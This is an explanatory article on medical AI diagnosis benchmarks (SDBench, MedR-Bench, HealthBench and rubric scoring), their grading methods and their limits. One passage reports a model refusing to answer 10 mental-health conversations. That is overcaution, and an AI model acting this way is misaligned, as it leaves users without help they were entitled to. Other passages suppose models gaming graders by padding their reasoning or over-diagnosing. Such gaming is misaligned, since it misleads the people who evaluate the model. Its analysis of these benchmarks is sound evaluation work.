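2. It can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. It can give a diagnosis only once, and this ends the case.
3. A second model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case report, including the diagnosis, and answers each request. If the first model asks about recent operations, the Gatekeeper mentions the knee replacement. If it orders "blood work", the Gatekeeper refuses because the request is too vague. If it orders a CT scan of the lung arteries, the Gatekeeper reports what the scan showed but does not interpret it.
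4. If the model orders a test that does not appear in the case report, the Gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the case.
5. The Judge compares the final diagnosis with the published one on the five-point scale.

SDBench also adds up the cost of visits and tests, so that a model can't do well simply by ordering every test. Each visit to a doctor costs $300. Consecutive questions count as one visit, which ends when the model orders a test. Asking five questions, ordering an X-ray and then asking two more questions therefore costs $600 plus the price of the X-ray. Software converts each test into a standard American billing code and looks up the price in a large US health system's 2023 list. It found a code for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimated the remaining prices.

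These totals are rough, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, because prices differ between hospitals and countries. They also don't directly count pain, risk or waiting time, so a cheap but painful test looks better than an expensive painless one.

### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft also built a system to take the test, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It instructs a single language model to play five doctors who discuss the case. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests per round that would best distinguish them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to poor-value tests, and a fifth checks the others' work for consistency.

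In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning the patient, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

*Science* published the peer-reviewed study on 22 October 2026. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. A Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that physicians without reference materials scored 22%, and gives results for a second set of cases from American emergency departments.

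| | Preprint, 2025 | *Science*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, journal cases | 79.9%, 81.9% or 85.5%, depending on settings | 83% |
| Physicians without aids, journal cases | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians with textbooks and the internet, journal cases | Not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | Not tested | 80% |
| Physicians, emergency cases | Not tested | 47% |

The preprint's average accuracy of 19.9% for physicians came from 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same Gatekeeper as the models, through a text chat, and gave 764 diagnoses. The best physician got 41% right. Their average is close to the 22% reported in *Science*, also for physicians without aids. The preprint's claim that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as doctors is compatible with the later claim that it was more than twice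 as accurate, because the later comparison uses physicians who could look things up.

The two sets of figures for MAI-DxO may come from different underlying models. The preprint's main results used o3. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a case in the *Science* paper that compares MAI-DxO with GPT-5, which the preprint did not test. The patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 by itself looked for a nerve disorder, while MAI-DxO identified previous stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

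Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the model inside it. In the preprint, o3 alone got 78.6% of cases right, and the simulated panel raised this to 81.9%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The panel's clearer benefit with o3 was to lower the average cost of a case from $7,850 to $4,735. With a budget limit, MAI-DxO got 79.9% right for about $2,400, less than the $2,963 the physicians spent. To reach 85.5%, it had to run several panels on each case, at a cost of $7,184.

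### Was the comparison with doctors fair?

Nori and colleagues barred the 21 physicians from using search engines, language models and other online sources, because a search could have turned up the published case and because they wanted to measure what the doctors themselves could do. They accepted that doctors normally look things up and called their baseline a first approximation. In the *Science* results, reference materials raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points but still left them 47 points behind MAI-DxO, so the restriction does not explain most of the gap. Effort may explain part of it. The physicians in the preprint had no time limit but averaged only 11.8 minutes per case, probably less than they would spend on a real patient with such a puzzling illness.

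The physicians were also generalists. 박 relays a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals would give such cases to specialists or to a team. Nori and colleagues agree that no single doctor could master the whole range. They ask whether an AI system should be compared with one physician or an entire hospital team, but they did not test a team.

Specialists would probably do better on cases in their own field. *Benchmarking LLMs on Authentic Cases from Medical Journals* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with medical experts on questions from published cases in 11 specialties. The experts did better within their own fields, while the models did better across the full range. MAI-DxO's lead over generalists is therefore weak evidence that it would beat the cardiologist who would see a patient with a rare heart disease.

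The journal chooses difficult, instructive cases, and no patient in SDBench is healthy. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. A system that always suspects something rare would suit this benchmark but could harm ordinary patients through needless tests and treatment.

The emergency cases in the *Science* paper are a partial reply, since MAI-DxO's lead on them was smaller but still large, at 33 points. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, describes them as scenarios from a database of emergency room admissions, so they may also include few healthy people. The simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better, as EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft's next study, with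 a Boston hospital, will test how well the system triages patients in emergency waiting rooms.

### Invented test results

An early version of the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the case report did not mention a requested test. The model or physician could then infer that the real doctors had not ordered that test, which was a clue and discouraged other sensible approaches. Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent results instead, and asked physicians to review 508 of its replies, including both real and invented results. The reviewers flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

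This is good evidence that the Gatekeeper does not leak answers, but it doesn't show that the invented results match what the patient's real tests would have found. Real tests can mislead: a scan can miss a small clot or show a harmless lump that distracts doctors. Because the Gatekeeper has the diagnosis and generates results to fit the case, its findings may point to the diagnosis more clearly than a hospital's would. The physicians received their findings from the same Gatekeeper, so this is a bigger problem for predicting performance on real patients than for comparing MAI-DxO with doctors.

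### Could the models have read the cases before?

Using published cases also risks *training-data contamination*, meaning that a model was trained on the test material. A model trained on the journal's report might reproduce the diagnosis from the opening lines alone. The journal keeps these cases behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accept that some developers may have trained models on them anyway.

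As a safeguard, MAI-DxO's developers set aside the 56 most recent cases until they had finished designing the system. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the 248 older cases and kept its advantage over models working alone. The physicians saw only these 56 cases, but the preprint's main figures for AI cover all 304. This difference does not explain the AI's lead over the physicians, because the models tended to do better on the newer cases.

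Memorization is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the high scores. MAI-DxO's accuracy also fell as Nori and colleagues tightened its budget, which suggests that it needed the test results and did not rely only on memorized diagnoses. Memorization could still have helped with some cases, since not all of the 56 were newer than the training data. A case that was new to o3 in 2025 may also be in the training data of a later model, so anyone who repeats the test will need newer cases.

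## How does MedR-Bench grade reasoning, and what did it find?

SDBench scores the final diagnosis and the cost of reaching it, but not the explanation. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedR-Bench, a benchmark that also scores the explanation and covers treatment as well as diagnosis. In early 2025, models wrote mostly accurate reasoning on it but rarely chose the same treatment as the patient's doctors. The grading method accounts for part of that gap.

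### Turning case reports into test cases

The patients come from case reports, articles in which doctors describe an unusual or instructive case. Qiu and colleagues collected 3,817 reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. They kept only reports published after July 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o then discarded reports that were not mainly about diagnosis or treatment and rewrote the rest in a standard format. This left 1,453 cases, 957 for diagnosis and 496 for treatment. Rare diseases account for 656 of the total.

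Each case has three parts:

- a *case summary*, with the patient's history, examination and test results (and, in treatment cases, the diagnosis)
- *reference reasoning*, which GPT-4o condensed from the report's discussion section
- a *reference answer*, the diagnosis or treatment given in the report

One patient is a three-week-old girl with vomiting, lethargy and darkening skin. Her doctors ran blood tests, hormone measurements, an ultrasound, a brain scan and a genetic test. The reference reasoning starts from signs that her adrenal glands were failing and rules out the most common cause because one hormone was low. It ends with a diagnosis of congenital lipoid adrenal hyperplasia, a rare inherited disorder that the genetic test confirmed.

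### Tests, diagnosis and treatment

MedR-Bench follows a patient's care through three stages.

In *test recommendation*, the model reads the case summary without the test results and requests tests. GPT-4o has the full record and reports the result of each one. If the record does not mention a test, GPT-4o replies that no information is available. Nori and colleagues removed this kind of reply from SDBench because it gave models a clue. The model gets one round of requests in one setting and up to five in another. The score is precision and recall against the tests in the case report.

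In *diagnosis*, the model names the disease after one round of requests, after several rounds, or when given all the test results. GPT-4o marks the answer right or wrong. It accepts synonyms and extra complications, and is instructed to ignore the cause of the disease. It might therefore accept "pulmonary embolism from fat that escaped from the bone" for the woman with the knee replacement, an answer that Nori and colleagues' scale would mark wrong.

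In *treatment planning*, the model receives everything, including the correct diagnosis, and proposes a plan. GPT-4o accepts a plan that matches the one in the report or includes it along with additional care. It can also accept a different plan if a web search finds evidence that the plan suits the disease.

### How the Reasoning Evaluator works

Qiu and colleagues told each model to write out its reasoning in numbered steps. They then graded the steps with a system built on GPT-4o, which they call the Reasoning Evaluator. It works like this:

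1. It sorts each step into one of four types. A *citation* only restates the patient's record, and a *repetition* restates an earlier step. A *redundancy* adds something new that does not help to reach the answer. *Reasoning* adds something new that does help, and only these steps count as effective.
2. For each effective step, it chooses search terms, enters them in a search engine such as Google, and summarises the top three pages.
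3. It compares the step with this summary and with the patient's record, then judges the step correct or wrong. If it is unsure, it can ask for another search.
4. It splits the reference reasoning into at most ten steps and checks whether each one appears in the model's reasoning.

These judgements produce three scores:

efficiency = effective steps ÷ all steps

factuality = correct effective steps ÷ effective steps

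completeness = reference steps found in the response ÷ all reference steps

Factuality is similar to precision, and completeness to recall. The test recommendation stage has no completeness score because case reports rarely explain why the doctors ordered each test.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes these ten steps about the woman who is breathless after her knee replacement.

| Step | Type | Fact check |
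|---|---|---|
| 1. She is 61 and had a knee replacement 12 days ago. | Citation | – |
| 2. Recent leg surgery raises the risk of a blood clot. | Reasoning | Correct |
| 3. The swollen, tender calf suggests a clot in the leg. | Reasoning | Correct |
| 4. Sudden breathlessness suggests that part of the clot has reached the lung. | Reasoning | Correct |
| 5. A normal heart tracing would rule out an embolism. | Reasoning | Wrong |
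| 6. The clear X-ray makes pneumonia and a collapsed lung less likely. | Reasoning | Correct |
| 7. Her operation makes a clot more likely. | Repetition | – |
| 8. Pain that worsens on breathing in is less typical of a heart attack. | Reasoning | Correct |
| 9. A CT scan of the lung arteries could confirm an embolism. | Reasoning | Correct |
| 10. The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. | Reasoning | Correct |

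Eight of the ten steps are effective, so efficiency is 0.80. Seven of those eight are correct, so factuality is 0.875.

Suppose the reference reasoning has six steps. The response contains four of them: the risk from surgery, the swollen calf, the X-ray as evidence against pneumonia, and the final diagnosis. It doesn't mention that low oxygen with a clear X-ray suggests a blocked artery, or that her normal blood pressure makes the embolism less immediately dangerous. Completeness is 4/6, or 0.67.

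The formulas give every step equal weight. The mistake in step 5 could lead a doctor to send the woman home after a normal heart tracing, but it lowers factuality no more than an error about a minor symptom would. A model could also raise its factuality by adding safe textbook statements, if GPT-4o judged them relevant.

The fact check may miss some errors because it covers only effective steps. If a model wrongly wrote that the X-ray showed the clot, GPT-4o might classify the sentence as a citation of the record and never check it.

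Completeness is also graded generously, because GPT-4o is instructed to accept a reference step if the response contains something "the same as or related to" it. A response that attributed the swollen calf to a pulled muscle might therefore get credit for the reference step about the calf.

MedR-Bench's efficiency score can penalise a summary of the case, whereas Revised-IDEA rewards one. In one MedR-Bench case, DeepSeek-R1 began its reasoning by summarising the patient's record. That step counted as ineffective, which lowered the efficiency score from 1 to 0.89. A good summary does more than copy the record, but the score depends on GPT-4o distinguishing the two.

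### How often the answers were right

Qiu and colleagues tested five reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores don't reflect what AI can do now.

| Model | Tests, precision | Tests, recall | Diagnosis after one round of tests | Diagnosis with all findings | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.50% | 43.61% | 71.79% | 89.76% | 30.51% |
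| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 22.77% | 43.12% | 68.55% | 86.83% | 25.66% |
| o3-mini | 33.75% | 38.47% | 64.99% | 83.91% | 27.03% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 24.43% | 39.90% | 63.74% | 85.06% | 20.89% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 41.78% | 37.88% | 66.77% | 84.43% | 30.65% |

*Test precision and recall are for a single round of requests.*

Even the best model asked for fewer than half of the tests that the doctors had reported, yet it got 72% of the diagnoses right. The newborn girl's case helps to explain how. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had lower recall because they didn't ask for the brain scan, which showed damage from low blood sugar, but both still diagnosed her correctly.

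Precision has a similar problem. Both models sensibly requested the girl's level of ACTH, the hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands, but the record had no result for it, so the test could count as unnecessary. Low scores at this stage therefore reflect what the doctors chose to write up as well as how well the models chose what to request.

Extra rounds of requests did not help the models find more of the reported tests. They often requested results they already had, or tests that GPT-4o had reported as unavailable. Diagnostic accuracy still improved for most models, and QwQ's rose from 63.74% to 74.71%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that going over the same results several times helped. Baichuan-M1's accuracy fell from 66.77% to 61.23%, possibly because a model of its size handled the longer conversation poorly.

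Every model scored at least 17 percentage points higher when given all the findings in the summary than after one round of requests. But those findings can include a result that nearly reveals the diagnosis. The girl's record names the gene whose mutation causes her disorder, and in another case a model's reasoning cites a biopsy that had already confirmed the diagnosis. Qiu and colleagues compare this setting to multiple-choice exam questions, which developers have spent years training their models to answer. The score of 71.79% is a better guide to how DeepSeek-R1 would do if it had to investigate a patient itself, although the model still started with a well-organised history.

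Treatment scores were far lower, and the top two models were effectively tied. Qiu and colleagues report that most models did worse on rare diseases, which they attribute to gaps in knowledge. The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek-R1 scored 30.51% overall and 27.27% on the 165 rare-disease treatment cases, but the 95% confidence interval for the lower score is about 20% to 34%, which includes the overall score. They also suggest that Baichuan-M1's score held steady because its medical training helped with rare diseases, but the same uncertainty means the results don't establish this.

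### How good the reasoning was

Qiu and colleagues describe the models' reasoning as generally reliable, with factuality above 90% but completeness of only 70–80%. Those figures mostly hold when the model is given all the findings, but not when it has to choose the tests.

| Model | Factuality, one round | Factuality, all findings | Factuality, treatment | Completeness, one round | Completeness, all findings | Completeness, treatment |
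|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.15% | 95.03% | 94.59% | 54.88% | 78.27% | 68.08% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 87.17% | 98.23% | 96.96% | 54.45% | 83.28% | 75.89% |
| o3-mini | 83.15% | 94.94% | 96.77% | 50.87% | 75.42% | 70.63% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.14% | 84.02% | 94.40% | 66.94% | 79.97% | 77.66% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 88.62% | 96.84% | 96.56% | 53.43% | 75.11% | 70.18% |

*"One round" and "all findings" refer to the diagnosis stage.*

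After one round of requests, between 11% and 17% of the effective steps were wrong. Qiu and colleagues think models are more likely to make things up when results are missing. This would be a serious weakness in practice, because doctors usually start with incomplete information.

Part of the fall in completeness comes from the scoring, because the reference reasoning draws on every test in the report. A model that never saw the girl's genetic result could not have cited it, so counting some of its steps as missing penalizes it a second time for not requesting the right tests.

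QwQ wrote at length, which gave it more chances both to mention the reference steps and to make errors. When given all the findings, it had an efficiency of only 71.20%, compared with 93–97% for the other models, and the lowest factuality of the five. But it covered more of the reference steps than any model except Gemini, and after one round of requests it covered the most.

DeepSeek-R1 produces a long stretch of thinking before its answer. Qiu and colleagues graded this text separately from the step-by-step explanation in the answer, which allowed them to compare the two.

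| DeepSeek-R1's completeness | Explanation in the answer | Thinking text |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis after one round | 54.88% | 67.59% |
| Diagnosis with all findings | 78.27% | 90.79% |
| Treatment | 68.08% | 80.48% |

In each setting, the thinking text covered about 12 points more of the reference steps than the explanation did. DeepSeek-R1 had therefore written down many of the steps that seemed to be missing, then left them out of its explanation. A doctor who reads only the explanation still misses them, but a fuller explanation may fix this without a better-informed model.

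Not all the missing steps were important, either. One treatment case involves a 68-year-old man with a rare form of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, an inherited condition that had made his skin extremely fragile. Qiu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's explanation missed four of the seven reference steps. Two of these only stated the aims of treatment, such as preventing injuries and keeping his heart healthy, which many doctors would not bother to write down. Qiu and colleagues also list managing cardiovascular risks as missing. The explanation did not mention regular scans, but it did recommend monitoring those risks and following up his blood pressure.

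The largest gap in the results is in treatment, where about 95% of the effective reasoning steps were correct but at most 31% of the plans were. A doctor can make only true statements about a disease and still choose the wrong treatment, because the choice depends on how the doctor weighs them. The gap may also be partly artificial, since good plans can be marked wrong for differing from the single reference plan, and GPT-4o was not very reliable at judging treatments.

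### Whose reasoning is the reference?

Whoever writes a case report knows the diagnosis before writing the discussion, and can leave out false leads and present the evidence in an order that leads to the answer. A doctor seeing the newborn girl for the first time might sensibly spend an hour worrying about meningitis. A model that also considered meningitis at length would get little credit for completeness if the report dealt with it in half a sentence.

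GPT-4o then tidied the reasoning further. For diagnosis cases, the instructions it was given describe a fixed pattern in which the doctor lists the possible diseases, rules out the less likely ones step by step and arrives at the most probable. The patient's doctors may not have reached the diagnosis that way.

For treatment cases, GPT-4o is told to explain why the treatment was chosen, using the patient's profile, but not to add information. Some of the reference reasoning may therefore be GPT-4o's own justification for what the doctors did. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative, MedThink-Bench, for which medical professionals wrote step-by-step reasoning for 500 questions.

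GPT-4o built the cases, supplied the test results and graded the answers, which makes its mistakes harder to detect. If it misread a case report, the misreading became part of the reference, and it then marked other models wrong for disagreeing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that converting the case reports may have introduced errors, and they released the cases and the models' responses so that clinicians could check them.

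### How accurate was the grader?

To test the grading, Qiu and colleagues had four people check samples of GPT-4o's judgements, 100 for each type.

| Judgement | GPT-4o was right |
|---|---|
| Is the step effective? | 98% |
| Is the step factually correct? | 99% |
| Does the reference step appear in the response? | 90% |
| Is the diagnosis correct? | 96% |
| Is the treatment plan correct? | 84% |

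These percentages are raw accuracy, not corrected for chance agreement, which matters most for the fact check. If 95% of effective steps really are correct, a grader that approved every step would be right 95% of the time. The main purpose of a factuality score is to catch errors, but a sample of 100 would contain only about five wrong steps, too few to show how reliably GPT-4o catches them.

The 90% for completeness is a problem for ranking the models because their completeness scores ranged only from 75% to 83% when they had all the findings. GPT-4o's grading mistakes could cancel out over hundreds of cases, but they could also favour certain styles, such as longer answers.

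The uncertainty is greatest for treatment. Suppose GPT-4o misjudged 16% of Baichuan-M1's plans, which scored 31%. The true score could be as low as about 15% if every mistake was a bad plan marked right, or as high as about 47% if every mistake was a good plan marked wrong. The mistakes probably went both ways, so the true score is likely to be closer to 31% than to either extreme. Even 47% is far below the diagnosis scores with all the findings, so it is reasonable to conclude that these models matched the doctors' treatment much less often than their diagnosis. The differences between models are too small to support a ranking.

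### Do newer models do better?

Newer models probably do better on MedR-Bench, but researchers have changed the grading, so it is hard to say by how much.

Warner and colleagues included all 1,453 MedR-Bench cases in their collection of medical benchmarks. For most of the open-ended tasks, they replaced older graders with GPT-5 mini and a second recent model. They ranked models by how often each beat the others across many benchmarks. GPT-5.2 had the highest win rate on the open-ended tasks, but a win rate cannot be converted into a percentage of correct treatments.

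They also noticed that some new graders have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers, which they call both a benefit and an issue. Correcting a bad reference makes the grading fairer to the model, but the scores are then no longer comparable with GPT-4o's.

Han, Fan and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores in *GSEM*. The GSEM system gives a language model a memory of lessons from earlier cases. The model attempts each training case several times. The system turns the successful attempts into advice and the failed ones into warnings, and records the conditions in which each lesson applies. For each new patient, the model looks up lessons that fit and follows links to related ones.

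One case shows why the conditions matter. A 50-year-old man had a cancer that was shrinking without further treatment, apparently because earlier radiotherapy had provoked an immune response. The reference plan was to keep monitoring him. A competing memory system retrieved a lesson about conflicting test results, dismissed the shrinkage and recommended starting a new cancer drug. GSEM recommended follow-up scans, with further treatment only if the cancer stopped shrinking.

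| System | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 87.87% | 57.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with a simple search for similar lessons | 92.40% | 84.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with GSEM | 94.22% | 94.59% |
| Qwen3.5-35B alone | 89.97% | 60.14% |
| Qwen3.5-35B with a simple search for similar lessons | 89.06% | 51.35% |
| Qwen3.5-35B with GSEM | 91.49% | 66.89% |

The best treatment scores, 31% and then 95% about a year later, are not directly comparable. Han and colleagues tested only 329 diagnosis cases and 148 treatment cases, and they used DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-35B both to write answers and to judge them. Either change could affect the scores. The case reports have also been free to read online since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them.

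The comparison between a model with and without GSEM is fairer because both versions answered the same cases. But the lessons came from other MedR-Bench cases, so DeepSeek-V3.2 may have learned what the benchmark's reference plans usually look like, as well as some medicine. The 27-point rise in its treatment score with the simple search is consistent with that explanation. Qwen3.5-35B got worse with the same search and gained only 7 points from GSEM, so the benefit depends heavily on which model uses the lessons.

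The reasoning scores are further evidence that the grader matters. Han and colleagues used the same three measures as Qiu and colleagues, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the grader. Factuality on the diagnosis cases ranged from 59% to 85% across four memory systems, while the models in the original study scored 84–98% when given all the findings. DeepSeek-V3.2 is newer than those models and is unlikely to know less medicine. Poorly chosen lessons may have introduced some errors, but a stricter grader probably explains much of the difference.

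Systems with better reasoning scores also did not reliably give more correct answers. One of the four systems, A-Mem, got 93.62% of the diagnoses right, although the grader judged only 61% of its effective steps correct. On treatment, GraphRAG had the highest average reasoning score (89.0 out of 100, compared with 84.3 for GSEM), but it chose the right plan less often than GSEM did (87.16% vs. 94.59%).

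## How does a rubric turn a clinical answer into a score?

A rubric divides the expected answer into criteria and gives points for each. MedR-Bench instead marks each treatment plan right or wrong, so a plan with the right drug but no follow-up may get the same mark as one that would kill the patient. Rubric writers decide which criteria to include, how many points each is worth and how many to deduct for a dangerous mistake, and these decisions can greatly change a response's score.

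### Writing the criteria

Clinicians usually start with the answer they expect from a good doctor and split it into statements that a grader can judge as met or not met. For example, a grader can check whether an answer "recommends a CT scan of the lung arteries", but two graders could reasonably disagree about whether it "manages the embolism well".

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out detailed rules for this step in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Each criterion describes one behaviour, and no medical claim can earn points twice in the same case. The wording has to match the strength of the evidence, so "suggestive of" a disease and "diagnostic of" it are different criteria. Each criterion's weight depends on clinical importance and possible harm, not on how many words it takes to make the point.

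The writers also add *negative criteria* for harmful content. A response that contains this content "meets" the criterion and loses points.

Here is an invented rubric for the woman who is breathless after her knee replacement. Her blood pressure is normal. The response being graded gives embolism as the diagnosis and recommends the scan and a drug to stop the clot growing. But it also recommends a clot-dissolving drug, despite the risk of severe bleeding.

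| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives pulmonary embolism as the most likely diagnosis | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends a CT scan of the lung arteries | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Starts a drug to stop the clot growing | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Checks her risk of bleeding before treatment | +3 | No | 0 |
| Says how long treatment should last | +2 | No | 0 |
| Checks her kidneys before the scan | +1 | Yes | 1 |
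| Recommends a clot-dissolving drug | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The response earns 15 of the 20 positive points and triggers an 8-point penalty.

### One response, three scores

| What happens to the penalty | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 15 ÷ 20 | 0.75 |
| Subtract it | (15 − 8) ÷ 20 | 0.35 |
| Void the item after any critical error | 0 ÷ 20 | 0 |

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, subtracts penalties from the score. Zhao and colleagues void any item that incurs a penalty when they calculate their main score, but ignore penalties when they break the results down by skill.

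When a rubric subtracts points for dangerous advice, a response can make up for the penalty with points earned elsewhere. A response that met every positive criterion but also recommended the clot-dissolving drug would score 0.60, while a safe but incomplete response with 11 points would score 0.55. Voiding the item prevents this, but it treats every listed error as equally disqualifying. It also means that if the grader wrongly flags a single error, the response loses all its points for that case.

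Benchmarks that subtract points also differ in how they handle totals below zero. A response that earned 4 points and triggered the penalty would score −0.20. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a single HealthBench conversation can have a negative score, which lowers the model's average. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) raises any negative score to zero before averaging, so further dangerous advice doesn't lower a score that has already reached zero.

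Another approach is to require a minimum number of criteria. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, wrote exactly 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases, with no weights or penalties. A response that meets fewer than 10 gets nothing, and above that its score rises evenly to 100%:

score = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

A response that meets 15 of the 30 criteria therefore scores 29% instead of 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the highest of 11 models, at 32.9%, although it met 52.1% of the criteria on average.

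The minimum of 10 came from doctors' answers. Physicians wrote responses to 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria (34%). The models' averages ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%, so a low rubric score does not necessarily mean that an answer is worse than a doctor's. The comparison also does not show that the models are better clinicians, because doctors may leave out things they consider obvious, and physicians graded the doctors' responses while a model graded the other models' responses.

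### How HealthBench works

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to Zheng and colleagues. Models generated most of the conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the criteria came from 262 physicians in 60 countries, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that the work took 11 months. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the conversation and the response, then judges each criterion separately.

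The criteria cover much more than medical accuracy. Some concern whether a response asks for missing information, tells the user to seek emergency care when necessary, or suits the user's level of knowledge. A score of 0.60 therefore does not mean that 60% of the medical advice was right. Physicians also agreed on 34 "consensus" criteria for use across many conversations, but *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians applying them still disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

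HealthBench does not label conversations by medical specialty, so a model's overall score could hide a weakness in one field. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) picked out 610 conversations about mental health and tested 20 models on them. The top five models scored between 0.610 and 0.627, too close together to rank. One of the five, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, refused to answer 10 of the conversations, and those refusals scored near or below zero. Excluding them would have raised its average from 0.620 to 0.631, nominally the highest of all.

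*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench's weights because people set them by hand without giving a clear reason for valuing one point over another. It also objects that the criteria have no formal link to medical evidence, so an answer graded as correct may not match official guidelines. The GAPS benchmark generates its rubrics from guidelines instead.

A later check of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, is fairly reassuring about the content of its criteria. *Position* (2026), a paper about medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the benchmark's 1,135 criteria with guidelines. It set aside 150 non-clinical criteria, such as those about formatting, and found a supporting passage for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%. Guidelines contradicted 28 and did not mention 67. For the other nine, the guidelines stated that evidence or consensus was lacking. This answers part of the objection,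 but a medically correct criterion can still have an arbitrary weight.

### Med Evidence Bench

Zhao and colleagues built Med Evidence Bench so that anyone could trace a criterion back to its evidence. Each criterion that makes a medical claim links to the supporting passage in a particular version of a guideline, textbook or similar document. These documents come from a controlled collection of about 40,000. Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals took part in the project.

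A software agent built on a language model checked whether the cited evidence applied to the patient in the case, including whether it matched the patient's age, the type of test and the units of measurement. The agent reported possible mismatches, and physicians revised the criteria until they were satisfied. The links between criteria and evidence should also show which criteria need review when a guideline changes, but Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested this.

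The benchmark has 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria, at three levels. Ten AI systems took it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence.

| Level | Items | What the model receives | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a guideline | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standard scenarios | 852 | A short case that states the question and the facts needed | 0.292–0.658 |
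| Real laboratory reports | 365 | A patient's full report, including irrelevant results, with the problem left unstated | 0.182–0.447 |

The main score, called the Evidence Trace Score, pools points across items:

score = points earned in items without a critical error ÷ all available positive points

Suppose a model earns 15 of 20 points on one item but makes a critical error, and earns 6 of 10 on another without one. The critical error reduces the first item to 0, so the model's score is (0 + 6) ÷ 30, or 0.20. Items with more points count for more, unlike in HealthBench, where every conversation counts equally. Guideline questions supply 8.3% of the available points, so they have little effect on the overall score. Overall scores ranged from 0.302 to 0.563.

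Critical errors include changing a patient's reported values, misusing a threshold and treating an unperformed test as if it had a result. These errors were rare. On the laboratory reports, models avoided 95.5% of the available penalty points on average. Each report has about two criteria for critical errors, so if their weights are similar, the average model lost at most about 9% of its items to this rule. The low scores must therefore come mainly from positive points that the models failed to earn.

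Zhao and colleagues divided those points into five stages of reasoning. In an item about fatty liver disease, for example, the calculation stage involves FIB-4, a number doctors use to estimate the risk of liver scarring.

| Stage, laboratory reports only | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identify the relevant information | 0.770 |
| Make any necessary calculation | 0.392 |
| State the rule that applies and name a source | 0.165 |
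| Apply the rule to the patient | 0.366 |
| Recommend what to do next | 0.160 |

The score for naming a rule and its source is hard to interpret because the models were asked to interpret the case but not to cite sources. The rubric gave points for citing a source, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose those points. Every model did better at applying a rule than at stating it with a source, which suggests this happened often.

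Criteria of this kind could have a large effect on the total, since they make up about a third of the positive criteria for the laboratory reports. Zhao and colleagues defend them by arguing that a citation lets a doctor check the advice. That is a good reason to want citations, but a fairer test would have told the models to provide them. Some models may also have lost points on recommendations because they took "interpret" literally and did not offer a plan unprompted.

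The prompts don't fully explain the low scores, though. Models also averaged only 0.392 for calculations and 0.366 for applying the rule. They usually noticed the abnormal results but often failed to work out what those results meant for the patient.

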